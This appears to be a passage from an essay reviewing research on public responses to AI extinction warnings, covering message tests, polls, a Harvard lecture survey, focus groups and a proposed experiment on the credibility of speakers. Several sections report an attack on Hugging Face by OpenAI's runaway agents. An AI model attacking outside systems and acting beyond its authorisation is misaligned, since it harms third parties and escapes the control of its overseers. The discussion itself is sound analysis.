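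The top score of 100 suggests that the index sets the strongest theme at 100 and measures the others against it, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. Social Change Lab also does its research for campaigners, and its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised them evidence they could use immediately. Still, two organisations using different methods in different countries both ranked extinction last. They disagree about what should come first, partly because the American test had no environmental theme. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If that holds more widely, warnings that leave people frightened or sad may prompt little action, and far less than warnings that make them furious with a company, whatever the warnings say about extinction.

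### Three reasons people might tune out extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for their result.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and by playing down or rejecting the reminder. On this account, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches readers' attention but then makes them defensive, so they dismiss it.

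People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can handle doubles every six months. After six months it can do two-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every six months will predict seven-hour tasks after three years, but it will be able to do 64-hour tasks. Warnings about AI that builds better AI depend on this kind of growth, so many listeners hear them as a leap from today's chatbots to the end of the world.

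The last explanation is a lack of personal relevance. People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but most people's idea of extinction comes from films, which make the danger familiar but also make it seem like entertainment.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. Their own results fit some of the three explanations better than others. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they didn't. In focus groups about children, participants kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that *The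 Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded in moving the public. They explain that Hiroshima and the Second World War had made such destruction personally relevant to viewers, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the fear of death didn't put those viewers off.

Personal relevance therefore looks like the strongest of the three explanations. It explains why messages about jobs and children did well, why nuclear war did better than AI takeover, and why people in the polls worry more about society than about themselves. Understanding exponential growth could strongly affect whether people believe a date like 2030, but the message test didn't examine it. An experiment could easily test this by teaching half the participants how doubling works before they read the warning.

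### The warnings of September 2026

The paper argued that warnings of extinction had "not produced sustained mobilization" and that most people were likely to dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Ten months after it came out, extinction led the news, and Coxon's equally stark post became the most widely seen warning the industry has produced.

Their prediction that people would dismiss the warnings was doubtful even when they made it. In October 2025, the month of their message test, a YouGov survey for Yahoo News found that 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is about double the share in The Argument's differently worded poll the following June, but if the public had been dismissing the idea, the figure should not have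 reached 53% under any wording.

Their claim about mobilisation has held up better. Polls barely moved in the autumn, hardly any voters named AI as their main issue, and the ballot measures that passed in November were about data centres. A month after the resignation, SmarterArticles made the same complaint, describing a reader who reads the warning, mentions it to someone in the room and asks a chatbot to draft an email within the hour.

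The LessWrong post compares a protest and a petition from before September. In February 2026 about 300 people came to a London protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. It was the group's biggest protest yet. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The difference is striking, but the comparison is not quite fair because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

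Extinction warnings seem to have mobilised some politicians and insiders but not many voters. Within about a day of Coxon's post, senators from both parties had responded, and a safety bill already in preparation gained momentum. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in Britain the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, had used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred members of parliament to back safety measures publicly. The (same) paper still argues that extinction is the wrong message for the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that politicians who feel no pressure from voters will drop the subject when the industry pushes back, and it is too early to say whether they are right.

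The September post is also a poor test of an extinction message on its own. Readers had just been through months of news about electricity bills, jobs and OpenAI's runaway agents, so they already had something concrete and recent to be angry about. That is close to what the paper said a successful message would need.

### Arguments on a page and in a lecture hall

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran four informal polls to see which arguments for AI risk persuade ordinary Americans. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

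In the main round, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. The gap between 20% and 15% is only weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone. Among 500 people, a gap this large would appear about one time in 17 even if those who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down.

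The details of the poll affected people's answers as much as the arguments did. In an early round of 40 people, the poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. Without the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. People also gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons marked with ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made small answers seem normal. Those who used the slider changed their answers most, in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider in the same spot twice. Any average p(doom) for the public therefore depends partly on the answer format.

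The music argument ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for how much it raised their estimates of the risk. A reader who calls a warning convincing may therefore mean only that it is well put. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the least effective at raising estimates. This is probably because it included the experts' estimate of around 5%, which was lower than most readers' initial estimates. A warning from someone like Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, might also reassure a listener who had started at 30%. However, only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could easily change in another sample.

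Wilson, the campaigner for a mass movement, got a much stronger result from a pilot in which people spent an average of about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson asked people whether their views had changed, while AI Impacts asked for an estimate before and after. People who have just read warnings know which answer the questioner hopes for, and few can say accurately how worried they were beforehand. The materials also differed, but the method probably explains much of the gap between 79% and 20%.

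A longer and more personal warning had a larger measured effect at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

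The 20-point rise in the median comes mostly from the answer scale. People chose between ranges such as 40% to 60% and 60% to 80%, and the published medians are the midpoints of those ranges. When the middle answer moves from one range to the next, the published median jumps by 20 points, even if hardly anyone changed their answer. The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

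About 180 people attended, so half the audience is missing from the comparison. Forty people answered only the first survey. If they had all answered the second survey and given the same answers, the share who went up would have been 22% instead of 33%. Those who left early may also have been the least impressed.

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the one-sentence statement of 2023, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll taken that year. Some people may have raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Soares also had a stake in the result, as an author of both the book and the study.

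Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible because newcomers have more to learn from an hour of argument, and politeness alone would not easily explain it. It suggests that warnings are much less likely to change people's minds once they have heard them. That may be one reason the polls moved so little in September 2026, when many Americans had been hearing about the danger for three years.

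### An incident in place of a chief executive

Engagious came closest to comparing a warning from AI executives with something else. In July and August 2026 it ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt while they listened to a script.

The July script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August more details had come out about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the attack. Many participants were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering to them. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect".

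The firm concluded that a message should begin with problems people already recognise, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It should then describe the Hugging Face attack, then future catastrophes caused by people using AI or by AI alone, and end with specific rules, such as government testing and a "kill switch". This order makes sense because each step makes the next easier to believe. It also reconciles the message tests with the wish to talk about extinction, which comes up only after jobs and children have caught the listener's attention.

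But Engagious never tried the steps in another order, so it can't know that the order mattered. It also didn't randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the attack. The two rounds used different people several weeks apart, and the second script changed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Any of these changes, or the news between rounds, could have helped. The published summary doesn't say how many people took part or how far the dials moved.

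Even so, the theory of credible warnings would predict this result, since outsiders could confirm the attack and it embarrassed the company responsible. A company that wants people to believe its warnings might do better to disclose its own accidents than to have its chief executive appear on television.

### The missing test of the messenger

No published experiment seems to have changed who gave an extinction warning while keeping the warning itself the same, though several come close. An early study of American and Dutch audiences, described in *Paper Summary*, used media items that included a video of Elon Musk and a CNN report about the physicist Stephen Hawking. The two items differed in content, so any difference in their effects could have come from the content instead of the speaker. The researchers also surveyed all participants before and after they saw the media items, but had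 no control group.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has the same problem, even though it used random assignment. AI experts read either a neutral magazine article or a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. These three made different arguments in different styles, so their effects can't be separated from those of their texts. Researchers who tested messages about AI's effects on the environment varied the messenger separately, and found little difference between a scientist and a journalist. But neither messenger had a product to sell, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to one who did.

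The closest model is still Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, in which students read the same article attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda. A modern version would attribute the same extinction warning to four speakers who differ in what they know and what they stand to gain.

| Speaker | Has seen unreleased models | Gains if the company prospers | Gave something up to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
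| Head of an AI company | Yes | A great deal | No |
| Current employee | Yes | Yes | Little, so far |
| Employee who resigned before receiving shares | Until recently | Little | Yes |
| Independent scientist | No | No | No |

If people discount warnings because they suspect marketing, the company head should persuade the fewest people and the scientist many more. If inside knowledge counts for more, the current employee should persuade more people than the scientist. If people respond to sacrifice, the employee who resigned should persuade more than either of them. If all four are equally persuasive, much of the argument about the developers' motives would matter less to public opinion than commentators assume.

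Famous names would confuse the result, because people already have opinions about Altman or Musk that have little to do with their jobs. Invented speakers would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to deceive the participants. It would be better to find four little-known people, one in each position, who are willing to sign the same paragraph. Participants would then read a real statement and a sentence about who signed it and what that person has at stake.

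Researchers should measure worry, perceived likelihood and trust in the speaker separately, and ask participants whether the speaker seemed insincere or only mistaken. They should also give participants a chance to act. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, recording signatures on real Change.org petitions. A second survey a month later would be worthwhile, because Hovland and Weiss found that distrust of a source fades faster than memory of what it said. A warning from a company head might therefore be the least persuasive at first but later become as persuasive as the others.

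Half of each group could also read a short account of the Hugging Face attack, to test whether evidence helps a distrusted speaker more than a trusted one. A ninth group would read an unrelated article. If 20% of people would sign a petition after one version and 25% after another, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 9,900 is a large sample, but smaller than the one Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a five-point difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they respond to the speakers would take about four times as many people.

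Such an experiment would have been more informative before September 2026. Participants have now heard a chief executive, a man who resigned and several of his colleagues say that AI could kill everyone, so the experiment would measure only the effect of one more warning. The researchers would also pay participants to read the whole warning. In ordinary life, people read a warning only if it reaches them, and the speaker's identity may have its largest effect on whether it does.
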